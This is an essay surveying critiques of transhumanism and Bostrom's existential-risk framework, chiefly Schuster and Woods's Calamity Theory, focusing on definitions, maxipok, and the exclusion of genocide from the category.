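# Posthumanist and Critical-Theory Critiques of Transhumanism and Existential-Risk Thought

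## Transhumanism, existential risk and their critics

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed the present limits of lifespan, body and mind. Existential-risk thought concerns events that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as an engineered pandemic that killed everyone. The two developed together around the turn of the century, mainly in the work of the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, and they share a picture of what humanity could become. Scholars in the humanities have since attacked that picture. In *Calamity Theory*, a book-length critique, Schuster and Woods (2021) dispute how Bostrom and his colleagues define catastrophe and reason about probability, but grant that the dangers are serious.

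Worry about human extinction is older than transhumanism. Beard and Torres (2024) trace it to the early nineteenth century in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*. Most naturalists had doubted that any species could die out until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to extinct mammoths and mastodons. Lord Byron imagined a lifeless Earth in his poem "Darkness" (1816), and Mary Shelley killed everyone but one man, mostly by plague, in *The Last Man* (1826). After the Second World War, scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and in 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. None of this depended on hopes of enhancing human beings. Bostrom added the idea that losing a possible future belongs in the same class as extinction,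 and the future he had in mind was transhumanist.

### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sizes up a risk along three dimensions. Scope is the number of people at risk, intensity is how badly each of them would fare, and probability is the best current estimate that the thing will happen. Leaving probability aside, he gets a grid of six boxes, with an example in each of the first five:

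| | Personal | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Endurable** | a stolen car | a recession in one country | thinning of the ozone layer |
| **Terminal** | a fatal car crash | genocide | existential risk |

A terminal outcome either annihilates its victims or cripples them permanently, so that they lose most of their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. A life sentence in prison is terminal on the personal scale. An endurable outcome can be horrific as long as recovery remains possible, and Bostrom classes a Nazi-style world empire that lasted ten years as endurable. An existential risk is one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classes genocide as terminal but local, and Schuster and Woods begin their attack with that classification.

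The estimate of probability is subjective, so a danger can count as an existential risk even if it later proves impossible. Bostrom counts the first atomic test as one because some people at the time feared that it would ignite the atmosphere. The people who had to decide did not yet have the physics showing that this could not happen.

He then sorts existential risks into four classes. He defines three of them in terms of "posthumanity", by which he means a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives.

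- **Bangs:** intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or by design.
- **Crunches:** human life goes on, but humanity can never develop into posthumanity.
- **Shrieks:** some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation arises and then slowly and irrevocably loses the things we value, or nearly all of them.

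The names come from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" and from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman. Bostrom ranks deliberate misuse of self-replicating nanotechnology as the most likely bang, with nuclear war second and a badly programmed superintelligence (an intellect far beyond human intellect in nearly every field) fourth. A crunch might happen because a stable world government halted technological progress or because the step to posthumanity proved too hard. His leading shriek is a single uploaded mind that makes itself vastly more intelligent and then stops others from doing the same. The main whimper is an evolutionary process in which fast-copying digital minds compete, and those that spend resources on play or art lose to those that do not.

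Under Bostrom's definition of a crunch, a peaceful society of mortal, unenhanced humans that lasted until the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable would have suffered an existential disaster if it had lost the chance of becoming anything else. Bostrom accepts this implication in general terms. He writes that without technology the chance of avoiding existential risks would be nil, because never developing a technological civilisation is one of the disasters on his list.

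The definition has since shifted. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, points out that Bostrom had already replaced "global" with "transgenerational" in a 2008 grid as the scope that an existential risk must reach. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, divides scope into five steps, from personal to pan-generational (affecting all or almost all future generations), and severity into three: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. An existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing. It threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" brings an open value judgement into the definition. Bostrom acknowledges this, noting that nobody can rank risks without a standard of value, and adopts a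 simplified one on which lives usually have positive value, the value of lives adds up, and it makes no difference when a life takes place.

Bostrom also renamed the four classes human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination, which correspond roughly to bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. The standard is now "technological maturity", meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. The term "posthumanity" no longer appears in the definitions, but much of its content remains. On Bostrom's account, a mature civilisation could settle space, redesign human biology and build artificial minds. He defines "humanity" as intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its species, and adds that permanently preventing any transformation of human biological nature may itself be an existential catastrophe.

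Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, gave a shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a definition Schuster and Woods quote in their first chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*. Extinction is then one of several ways to destroy that potential, and the definition depends on what "potential" means.

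Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers dropping "potential" from the definition of existential catastrophe and referring only to extinction, but finds this inadequate. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the definition has to specify "premature" extinction. The end of *Homo sapiens* need not be bad if successors with the same morally relevant properties take over. The definition also misses some of the cases that worry people most, such as a totalitarian regime that technology makes permanent, or a nuclear war that leaves a small remnant permanently at subsistence level. Greaves next considers defining a catastrophe by the value it actually destroys, but then nobody living under a totalitarian regime could be certain that a catastrophe had happened, because the regime might yet fall.

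She ends up favouring a loss of expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability and adding the results. She suggests, without claiming to prove it, that "potential" amounts to the same thing when properly spelled out. She counts anything about as bad as premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, and acknowledges that this works only if extinction is enormously bad. Some theories about the value of future people don't clearly support that premise. The critics are therefore right that a contested theory of value is built into the concept, though philosophers sympathetic to the field have also said so.

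Many researchers avoid the problem by using a looser term, "global catastrophic risk", which means a risk of very great worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. Bostrom co-edited a book under that title in 2008, and Schuster and Woods acknowledge that most scholars in the field have moved the discussion towards this broader class.

### Maxipok

Bostrom's rule of thumb, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster.

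Maxipok ranks actions only by the probability of an okay outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. If a government could fund either a programme that would lift a large population out of poverty or a survey that would make an undetected asteroid strike slightly less likely, under maxipok it should fund the survey, unless the poverty programme would lower existential risk by more. All okay outcomes also count equally, so a just and prosperous world ranks no higher than a wretched one that could still recover. Bostrom accepts this because the stakes are so large. If an existential disaster would destroy nearly all of the future's potential value, a small reduction in its probability may outweigh a large and certain benefit now.

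Bostrom calls the rule a "prima facie suggestion", since there are other moral aims, and in the later paper he confines it to cases where people act from an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. Within those limits, the rule is meant to set priorities, above all to draw effort away from what he calls feel-good projects.

Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, an older principle of choosing the action with the best worst case. Bostrom shows that maximin is useless here because extinction is possible whatever anyone does. For example, a collapse of the vacuum that started in a distant galaxy could reach Earth at any moment. The worst case is therefore always extinction, and the best action on that assumption is to enjoy the time left.

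The word "okay" is misleading, though. Bostrom counts a crunch as a disaster, so a future in which people stay permanently as they are is not an okay outcome, however content they may be. Schuster and Woods highlight this in *Endgame Philosophy* with the line "To just be okay is not okay." Their reading of the 2002 text is accurate, but it is less clear that the point matters in practice. Many of the measures Bostrom recommends in the same paper (asteroid tracking, pandemic defences, outside review of hazardous physics experiments) would appeal equally to someone with no wish to become posthuman. His enthusiasm for getting superintelligence early is an exception.

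### From the Extropians to Oxford

The study of existential risk has documented transhumanist origins. Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* describes how Bostrom in the 1990s joined the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists whose name plays on "entropy", the natural tendency towards decay. Other members included the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who at first welcomed AI and later feared it. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. He was at Yale when his paper on existential risks came out in 2002, and had moved to Oxford by 2003.

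Two years later the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of the gift paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The first grant covered a few people for three years. They worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement but also studied catastrophes, and one influential early paper set out what engineers would need to copy a human brain into a computer. In the early 2010s, as machine learning improved, Bostrom was writing a book about catastrophic risks, and its chapter on AI grew into the whole book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute largely wound down its enhancement research in the same period. Elon Musk praised the book and gave money. Ord, one of the institute's first recruits, helped to found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum. Its donors later supported much of the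 thinking that came out of Oxford.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, after nineteen years. Its farewell statement referred to "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had housed it.

By then, other groups were also studying the subject. In The Good Robot's podcast interview *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, the two critics name the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and further groups in Boston and at Stanford. They also dwell on the field's funding by Musk and Jaan Tallinn of Skype, who have put millions of dollars into it. Schuster and Woods are drawn to studying the field partly because it might reveal something about the ideology of Silicon Valley.

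Objections to transhumanism may not apply to all of existential-risk research, whose history Beard and Torres divide into three waves. The first, in the 2000s, was explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. The second grew with effective altruism after 2009 and took its ethics from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The third came out of contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy; its researchers study how global systems fail and are comparatively uninterested in ethics. Beard and Torres warn against treating the waves as rival schools, since many scholars have moved between them and no wave has replaced the others.

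Schuster and Woods make a similar concession in The Good Robot interview. Their book concentrates on the early philosophical model, while many people who now work on existential risk do policy-relevant analysis that does not use it. An argument against treating a human future as a "crunch" therefore applies directly to Bostrom's 2002 work but hardly applies to a researcher who models harvests after a volcanic eruption. They think the early model still matters because it is the version that reached the public through magazines and widely watched lectures.

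### Two meanings of "posthuman"

Transhumanists and their critics use the word "posthuman" to mean different things. Bostrom uses it for what a person might become after enough enhancement. In critical posthumanism, a school in the humanities, becoming posthuman means leaving behind humanism, or at least its picture of the human as separate from, and above, animals, bodies and machines. This doesn't require any technological enhancement.

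In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter distinguishes two readings of "posthumanism". It can mean talk about a being that comes after the human ("posthuman" plus "-ism") or thinking that comes after humanism ("post-" plus "humanism"). The popular story in which humans become cyborgs and then something better belongs to the first reading, and Herbrechter prefers to call it transhumanism, since "trans-" suggests going beyond.

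He rejects only humanism's exclusivity, the practice of defining humans as different in kind from other animals and from technical objects, and calls its cultural, moral and scientific achievements undeniable. He argues that humans became what they are through entanglement with other living things and with their tools. But he says humans now have to make decisions in the interest of as many of the planet's inhabitants as possible, and he warns his colleagues against arguing humans "out of the picture" during a crisis that humans caused.

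Schuster and Woods draw the same distinction in The Good Robot interview, using the work of Cary Wolfe, a theorist of posthumanism. They report his view that transhumanism is an extreme form of humanism. It selects certain human traits, generally rationality, detaches them from the body and multiplies them, so its posthuman would still be the humanist ideal, with more computing power. Posthumanists of Wolfe's kind reply that the concept of the human was the problem to begin with, because people who picture themselves as disembodied intelligence lose sight of the relations that made them.

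That reversal fits the technologists who dream of uploading minds, but it fits Bostrom a little less well. He too denies that the boundaries of the species *Homo sapiens* carry any moral weight, which is close to something a critical posthumanist might say. They disagree about what matters instead. Bostrom's definition protects intelligent life and its potential, whereas Herbrechter and Wolfe look to bodies and relations.

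Herbrechter admits that the vocabulary is a "conceptual mess", and some of the confusion is on his own side. He reads the philosopher Rosi Braidotti as saying that people whom humanism never counted as fully human may already be posthuman, in a political sense unrelated to technology. He also concedes that early cyberneticists began treating humans as flows of information decades before theorists in the humanities took up the subject, and he thinks these theorists sometimes supply ideas to the technological capitalism they mean to criticise.

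### Calamity Theory and its company

Critical posthumanism overlaps with the wider field of critical theory, which here means social criticism that examines whose power an idea serves. The field runs from the Frankfurt School, a group of German thinkers that included Theodor Adorno, to feminist, decolonial and Black studies. Adorno's remarks on the word "humanity", which Schuster and Woods take up in *Endgame Philosophy*, are an example of such criticism. He argued that appeals to humanity in general hide the difference between hunger and abundance, so that a self-interested project can pass for a service to mankind. The critic therefore asks who is speaking, who benefits and who has been left out. These questions can expose a bias in a theory but cannot by themselves show that the theory is false. A defender of existential-risk research can accept Adorno's argument and still ask whether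 a given pathogen might kill everyone.

Schuster and Woods's *Calamity Theory* is the main work in which these traditions directly address Bostrom's texts. Schuster is a scholar of American literature and environmental thought at Western University in Ontario and came to the subject from research on animal extinction. Woods was teaching English at the University of British Columbia when the book appeared, according to its biographical note, and later moved to communication studies at McMaster University. The book devotes a chapter to each of the three critiques mentioned in its subtitle.

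The first critique concerns Bostrom's definitions and style. Schuster and Woods argue that he defines "existential" so narrowly that genocide does not qualify, and that his style obscures the fact that this is a choice. His typologies and lists are quick to read and resemble a government briefing, but they leave little room for argument, and terms such as "technological arrest" become jargon before anyone has examined them. The 2002 paper partly supports this criticism, since it gives whole categories of disaster a paragraph apiece. Their further claim that Bostrom cites very few philosophers of any school is harder to sustain for that paper, which cites David Lewis, Richard Jeffrey, Hilary Putnam, John Leslie and John Rawls, among others. But it has almost no contact with the continental European tradition from which Schuster and Woods write.

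Schuster and Woods's second critique is of how Bostrom uses probability. He ranks his bangs from most to least likely but doesn't give a figure for each. They call this a "rhetoric of probability", which uses the language of calculation to encourage speculation but involves little calculation. Bostrom had said he offered the ranking more as a basis for discussion than as a firm assertion, so the dispute is partly about whether a guess does harm even when it is presented as a guess.

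The third, in the chapter *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, starts from Schuster and Woods's report that they found no essay or interview in which anyone in the field discusses what "existential" means. The word has a long history in philosophy. Thinkers from Søren Kierkegaard to Simone de Beauvoir began with the individual, embodied person who knows that she will die, and they treated this finitude as a condition of a meaningful life. Bostrom shares their preoccupation with death but lists it among the problems to solve. In the 2002 paper, he remarks that if a desirable future must include most people now alive, the current 150,000 deaths a day are part of an ongoing and potentially existential disaster, but he leaves open whether it must include them.

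A defender might reply that the shared word is a coincidence, and that "existential" in "existential risk" refers only to whether humanity exists. Even that reading doesn't fit well, since crunches and shrieks leave many people in existence. Greaves has some sympathy with those who find the term odd for this reason, but keeps it for continuity with earlier discussion. Renaming the field would not answer Schuster and Woods's deeper question, which is whether a life freed from finitude would keep what makes human lives matter. They admit that existential philosophy alone will not stop a catastrophe. But they claim that care, cooperation and technologies that help people live together have made recent disasters such as COVID-19 survivable, and that people can improve these without aiming at a posthuman condition.

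The book draws much of its criticism from writers on other subjects, usually climate change or the Anthropocene (the proposed name for an age in which humans reshape the planet). Kyle Powys Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar, argues that Indigenous peoples have already endured under colonialism the collapses that many non-Indigenous people dread. Winona LaDuke, an Ojibwe activist and writer, connects the disappearance of Indigenous peoples with the loss of animal and plant species. Stacy Alaimo objects that viewing the human species as a whole hides poverty, drought and displacement. Kathryn Yusoff, a geographer, argues that the "we" of the Anthropocene silences the people whose subjugation it leaves out. Molly Wallace, in *Risk Criticism*, describes how corporations move dangers to countries with weaker regulation. N. Katherine Hayles, in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), found the wish to leave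 the body behind already present in early cybernetics.

Émile Torres is probably the critic who knows the field most closely. Torres once defined existential risk in terms of the cosmic resources that humanity might fail to exploit. Later, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru grouped transhumanism, longtermism and five related movements under the acronym TESCREAL.

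## The definition of existential risk and the exclusion of genocide

Schuster and Woods begin *Endgame Philosophy* with Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which requires a risk to be both global and terminal. Genocide is terminal for its victims but not global. Bostrom uses it as his example of a "local terminal risk" and adds in brackets that the annihilation of a people "happened to several Indian nations". The world wars and the great epidemics don't qualify either, because humanity recovered from them. By this definition, nothing in recorded history has been an existential disaster, and the worst things people have done to one another fall outside the category Bostrom wants altruists to put first.

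Schuster and Woods call this callous. They also think it useless as a measure, since nobody would be left to confirm that an existential event had happened. The second complaint is weak because it applies only to extinction, while Bostrom's definition also covers permanent ruin with survivors. Governments also routinely try to prevent events that have never happened, such as an all-out nuclear war. Assessing the charge of callousness requires a closer look at what Bostrom wrote.

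### The "ripples" passage and the population graph

The most quoted sentence comes from a discussion in Bostrom's 2002 paper of why people are badly prepared for existential risks. Bostrom argues that human attitudes to danger come from long trial and error. His list of familiar dangers includes poisonous foods, Chernobyl, both world wars, smallpox and AIDS. He writes that these events are tragic for the people immediately affected, but that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He adds that they have not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or determined the long-term fate of the species.

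The point about trial and error is sound, since nobody can learn from an extinction, but it doesn't depend on comparing past catastrophes to ripples. The claims that follow are harder to defend. The Second World War adds little to the total of human suffering only if that total is enormous, and any event looks small against a large enough total. As for the fate of the species, a few lines later Bostrom dates the first man-made existential risk to the first test of an atomic bomb. The United States built that bomb to fight the Second World War, so if nuclear weapons changed humanity's prospects, the war did too.

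Bostrom returned to the theme in 2013 with a graph of world population since 1900. His caption says that the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register", although a reader who looks closely may just make out a slight slowing of growth. Schuster and Woods argue that the graph reduces humanity to a data point. In their view, the rising line makes humanity seem to have moved on, and makes a disputed opinion about what counts as existential seem confirmed by the data.

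Bostrom uses the graph more narrowly, to warn against imagining an existential catastrophe as a slightly worse version of the last century's worst disaster. He then says that even a steep fall in the line would fail to convey the loss, because what matters most is the destroyed future. So his definition doesn't rest on the graph, and Schuster and Woods overstate its role. They are right about what it hides, though. The Nazis murdered about six million Jews, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the people then alive. A loss of that proportion barely changes the world total, but a graph of Europe's Jewish population over the same years would fall steeply.

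### Whether genocide meets Bostrom's second clause

Schuster and Woods also argue that genocide is an existential risk by Bostrom's own definition. Besides annihilation, the definition covers any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life. *Endgame Philosophy* argues that people who commit genocide want to permanently change the human condition by removing some ways of being human from the Earth and imposing another, with new rules.

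Support for this comes from Hannah Arendt, a German-Jewish political theorist who escaped the Nazis and wrote about totalitarian rule. Arendt held that totalitarian ideologies aim to transform human nature, and she called the concentration camps "the laboratories where changes in human nature are tested". She also described how a regime can remove people from political life altogether, leaving them no standing to act or make a claim. Schuster and Woods count that as the loss of a person's existential condition, even if the person survives.

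Bostrom's framework covers more of the Nazi case than he acknowledges. He classes his example of a Nazi-style empire as endurable because it lasts only a decade. If it had ruled the world permanently, it would have been an existential disaster, and in a note to the 2013 paper he worries that surveillance and "neurochemical manipulation" might one day make a regime impossible to overthrow. He also measures risk by what people could reasonably believe at the time, which is why he counts the first atomic test as an existential risk. A well-informed person in 1941 could not have ruled out lasting Nazi domination of much of the world, so by that standard the Nazi project may have carried some existential risk before anyone had an atomic bomb. Bostrom similarly concedes that plagues and comets could count as early existential risks because people at the time had so little information.

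Arendt's argument does not cover every genocide. The organisers of the 1994 genocide of the Tutsi in Rwanda meant to destroy a people, but they had no prospect of dictating how the rest of the world lived. To include such a case in the definition of existential risk, Schuster and Woods need the further premise that the loss of any one way of being human drastically reduces the potential of humanity as a whole.

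Bostrom himself quotes a view that gives that premise some support. In discussing moral outlooks other than utilitarianism, he cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases concern for the future on a commitment to humanity as a network of shared projects. Adams includes among them particular cultural traditions "in all their accidental historic and ethnic diversity". On a view like his, the end of a people is a permanent loss to the human project. It is less clear that the loss is drastic in Bostrom's sense, and Schuster and Woods offer no way of judging how much of humanity's potential is lost when one people ceases to exist.

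Bostrom's later grid obscures the issue because its single scale for scope, from personal to pan-generational, conflates how many people a disaster affects with how long it lasts. The destruction of a people affects one group permanently, but Bostrom classifies it as "local".

Schuster and Woods draw a further conclusion from Arendt. They argue that no political or technical arrangement can make people permanently safe from one another, so the best protection lies in durable public institutions and shared long-term goods. They also claim that attempts to solve existential risk once and for all, by fixing a controllable definition of the human, are "precisely the origin of genocidal logics". They give no historical example. Perpetrators of genocide do often describe their victims as a mortal threat, but usually to their own nation or race. Fear for the survival of humanity is a different motive,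 and *Endgame Philosophy* does not contain enough history to connect the two.

### Whose world, and whose humanity

Bostrom thinks there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from a very large asteroid or comet. Kyle Whyte's work on climate change, which Schuster and Woods quote, gives reason to question that date. Whyte says Indigenous peoples have already endured collapses under colonialism, including the loss of species, forced relocation and the disintegration of cultures. Many Indigenous people therefore see themselves as living after an apocalypse. He argues that people who call the present danger unprecedented conveniently distance themselves from past violence and undervalue what its survivors know.

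In The Good Robot interview, Schuster and Woods apply this to the study of the future in general. They find it odd to imagine a distant extinction and then use it to play down colonial genocide and twentieth-century wars. They do not object to speculation or planning for risk, but they want people who do it to study history as well. Kerry Mackereth, one of the hosts, adds the famines of the British Empire, which she thinks people still fail to recognise as an existential risk to the groups who suffered them.

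Whyte's argument can't show that human extinction would be no worse than what colonised peoples suffered, because some of those peoples survived and rebuilt, which nobody could do after extinction. But existential-risk researchers could use his point about knowledge. Bostrom distinguishes endurable from terminal disasters by whether people can recover, and communities that kept a language or a system of government through conquest and removal are among the best evidence of how recovery happens. Schuster and Woods say they found no sign that Bostrom, or anyone else in the field, had learned about Indigenous responses to genocide.

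Yusoff objects that talk of a single human "we" silences the people whose subjugation it overlooks. Schuster and Woods extend this objection to the technologies that existential-risk writers expect to save humanity. These technologies will need minerals, which companies extract largely from Brown and Black communities, so the people harmed by extraction may not be the ones who benefit most. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives grounds for this worry. He would ideally have everyone share the cost of reducing existential risk fairly, but if that proves impossible, he still wants a system that supplies close to the optimal amount of risk reduction. That position is defensible when everyone's life is at stake, but it leaves open who would bear the unfair share.

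Schuster and Woods also draw on Adorno, who called "humanity", once it has become jargon, "the most general and empty form of privilege". He was criticizing the language of existential philosophy, especially Martin Heidegger's. This is slightly awkward for Schuster and Woods, who want to bring existential philosophy back into the discussion, but it does not affect the point about the word.

### What the database counts can show

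Bostrom has long complained that scholars neglect human extinction. In 2002 he wrote that there was more scholarly work on the dung fly than on existential risks. In 2013 he reported a search of Scopus, a large database of academic papers. According to Schuster and Woods, it found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. In March 2020 they ran a similar search, adding some terms of their own, and also searched JSTOR, which mainly covers the humanities and social sciences.

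| Search term | Scopus | JSTOR |
|---|---|---|
| human extinction | 100 | 66,809 |
| genocide | 7,166 | 43,926 |
| extinction | 138,280 | 134,089 |
| dung beetles | 2,103 | no figure given |

They warn that the figures for "extinction" are too high because psychologists use the word for something unrelated. A search for "existential risk" returned just over 100 results in each database. They conclude that Bostrom misses a huge body of research on mass death because he searches for his own terms.

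The Scopus column supports them up to a point, with about 72 papers on genocide for every one on human extinction. In JSTOR, human extinction is well ahead, but the count of 66,809 works about it in the humanities and social sciences is hard to believe. JSTOR normally searches the full text of each document, so the search probably picked up many that merely contain the words "human" and "extinction".

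The search shows that existential-risk scholars could have drawn on a large literature on genocide and its prevention, which is a fair criticism of a field that describes itself as interdisciplinary. Bostrom partly anticipated this criticism in a note, where he says that few works treat existential risk as such but that much academic work bears on particular risks. Neither column settles whether genocide belongs in his category, and a reader who accepts his definition will take 100 papers against 7,166 as proof that he was right about neglect.

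### Ninety-nine per cent and a hundred per cent

Bostrom takes his reason for treating extinction as a separate category from Derek Parfit, an Oxford moral philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped much of the later thinking about future generations. In the passage Bostrom quotes, Parfit asks the reader to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believes most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

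Parfit's reason is the length of the future. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion. If all that possible history were a single day, he says, only a fraction of a second would have passed so far. This is accurate, since five thousand years out of a billion is equivalent to just under half a second in a day.

With today's world population of about eight billion, the first war would kill about 7.92 billion people and leave 80 million alive. The second would kill those 80 million as well. If only deaths count, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as great as the difference between the first war and the second. Parfit's verdict therefore depends on also counting people who would never be born.

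Bostrom's most cautious estimate, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds, is that 10<sup>16</sup> people (ten million billion) could still live on Earth. Even if the loss of one such life counts for only a millionth as much as a death today, the lost future weighs as much as ten billion deaths, and the second step is worse than the first. If the loss of those lives counts for nothing, the second step adds only 80 million deaths.

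Some philosophers think the loss of future lives counts for nothing, or close to it. On the "person-affecting" view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who never exists cannot be worse off. The article accompanying Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* explains the attraction of this view, but adds that it is hard to explain on this view why creating even a wonderfully good life would be better than not creating it. Greaves mentions two other reasons someone may not find extinction bad: they may give relieving suffering a very strong priority over increasing happiness, or they may think that humans do more harm to other species than their own lives are worth.

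The opposite intuition is strong too. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a reply to two critical essays by Torres, asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth turned out to be sterile. Many people would grieve for the children they had wanted, but there would be a further loss, because nobody after them would hear music or laugh at a joke. Other reasons to fear extinction don't depend on estimates of how many people would live in the future. One, raised by Hear This Idea, is that extinction would betray the trust of earlier generations, who worked for the sake of those who would come later.

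Parfit's comparison also relies on the assumption, made explicit by Hear This Idea, that the surviving one per cent eventually rebuild civilisation. If they never could, the first war would already have destroyed most of the future, and the second would be worse mainly because of the last 80 million deaths. How much worse the second war is therefore depends partly on the factual question of whether a small, devastated population can rebuild.

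The genocide objection is strongest here, because the comparison gives the same result whoever the 80 million survivors are. A war that killed 99 per cent of humanity could leave survivors in only a few remote regions and wipe out most of the world's peoples, along with their languages. Under Bostrom's framework, this would count as a recoverable disaster containing thousands of local terminal ones, as long as someone rebuilt. Schuster and Woods can agree with Parfit that the second war is worse and still reject the idea that "humanity" has recovered, if that means the survivors' success makes up for the peoples who are gone. Parfit was comparing total losses, and his argument doesn't address this objection.

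### Classification and priority

The usual reply to the genocide objection is that classifying events does not rank how much grief they deserve. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* argues, in a discussion of climate change, that calling one horrible event a genocide and another a murder does not imply approval of murder. By the same reasoning, distinguishing genocide from extinction does not imply approval of genocide.

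Bostrom writes that calling a risk endurable is "evidently not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious", and that a world war or a short-lived Nazi-style empire could be terminal for the ethnic groups it persecuted. *Response to Recent Criticisms* gives the context for a notorious line in which he calls a disaster that humanity could recover from "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In the next sentence, he suggests that, morally, people should perhaps regard both the collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes".

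This answers the charge that Bostrom is indifferent to genocide, but he plainly ranks it below existential risk. In the 2013 paper, he says that existential risks are more serious than any other kind of risk of the same probability. He describes research on global catastrophes that carry little existential risk as a "diversion" from the main task. He also raises the possibility of keeping the total amount of public concern roughly constant, so that people who came to worry more about existential risk would worry less about smaller risks, such as terrorist attacks and natural disasters that kill a few thousand people. He means this as a protection against governments that exploit fear, but it would still involve people caring less about some deaths than they do now.

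The murder analogy also fails because he pairs "existential risk" with maxipok, his rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential disaster, while the words "murder" and "genocide" carry no rule about where to spend money. If a foundation could either prevent a likely genocide or make human extinction very slightly less likely, it should choose the second under maxipok, unless the genocide would raise existential risk by more than the second option would lower it.

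Bostrom's limits on maxipok matter here, since he accepts that there are other moral aims. A state that has signed the Genocide Convention has promised to prevent genocide, and nothing in maxipok cancels that promise. *Response to Recent Criticisms* is most persuasive when it stops denying the ranking and defends it as triage. Time and money are limited, so anyone who works on one disaster neglects another, and a climate activist faces the same accusation from people who are hungry today. This is a serious defence, but it succeeds only if the priorities are justified, which again depends on how much the unborn count.

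A ranking of catastrophes by size cannot show whether the victims were targeted for who they are. Bostrom starts from genocide to argue that destroying humanity would be wrong. If a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, then killing everyone is presumably wrong too. He remarks in a note that killing everyone "would at least be impartial", whereas genocide is often racist or nationalist. His grid leaves out this difference. It would put an earthquake that happened to wipe out a small nation in the same box as a genocide that did so on purpose, yet much of the horror of genocide lies in the choice of victims because of who they are.

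### Later definitions

Belfield (2021), who defends the field, accepts in *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism* that many criticisms of Bostrom's early texts "strike true" but argues that newer accounts escape them, especially Ord's definition of existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential. Ord's definition answers the complaint about transhumanism fairly well, since a humanity that freely decided against enhancement need not have destroyed its potential. But it makes almost no difference to the exclusion of genocide, because humanity's potential as a whole would survive the destruction of one people under Ord's definition, just as it does under Bostrom's.

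Genocide fits more easily under Greaves's preferred definition, which is based on lost expected value and does not require the event to be global. A genocide in one country would qualify if, for example, it made a permanent worldwide tyranny far more likely or started a war from which civilisation could not recover. Most genocides would still be excluded, but on the basis of a judgement about their consequences, which historians and political scientists could dispute. Greaves also allows in a footnote that a large enough loss of some value other than welfare could count in principle. Someone who thinks that the variety of human cultures has great value in itself could argue on that basis that a genocide qualifies.

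Greaves's paper also helps explain why the two sides so often misunderstand each other. She considers whether a catastrophe must be terrible in itself, apart from its later effects. That requirement seems reasonable for events like the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004, which people call a catastrophe partly because of the deaths it involved. She thinks the requirement fails for existential catastrophes, because most of the loss lies in the centuries that follow. Critics who bring up genocide are mainly talking about what happens to the victims, so a theory built around later effects will always seem to them to leave out the crime itself.

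Much of the field has since moved to a lower threshold. *Democratising Risk* describes scholars as studying human extinction and global catastrophes together. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has published an analysis that distinguishes catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions of people from those that kill everyone. Its author avoids the terms "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" because people use them in different ways and because which label fits an event can depend on its long-term consequences.

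This avoids the dispute about potential, but it still doesn't cover genocide. The Second World War killed fewer than a hundred million people, and the Holocaust about six million, so both fall below the lower of the two levels. A lower threshold would cover the largest genocides but not smaller ones, such as those against the small nations in Bostrom's example.

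## Intelligence as the measure of what must survive

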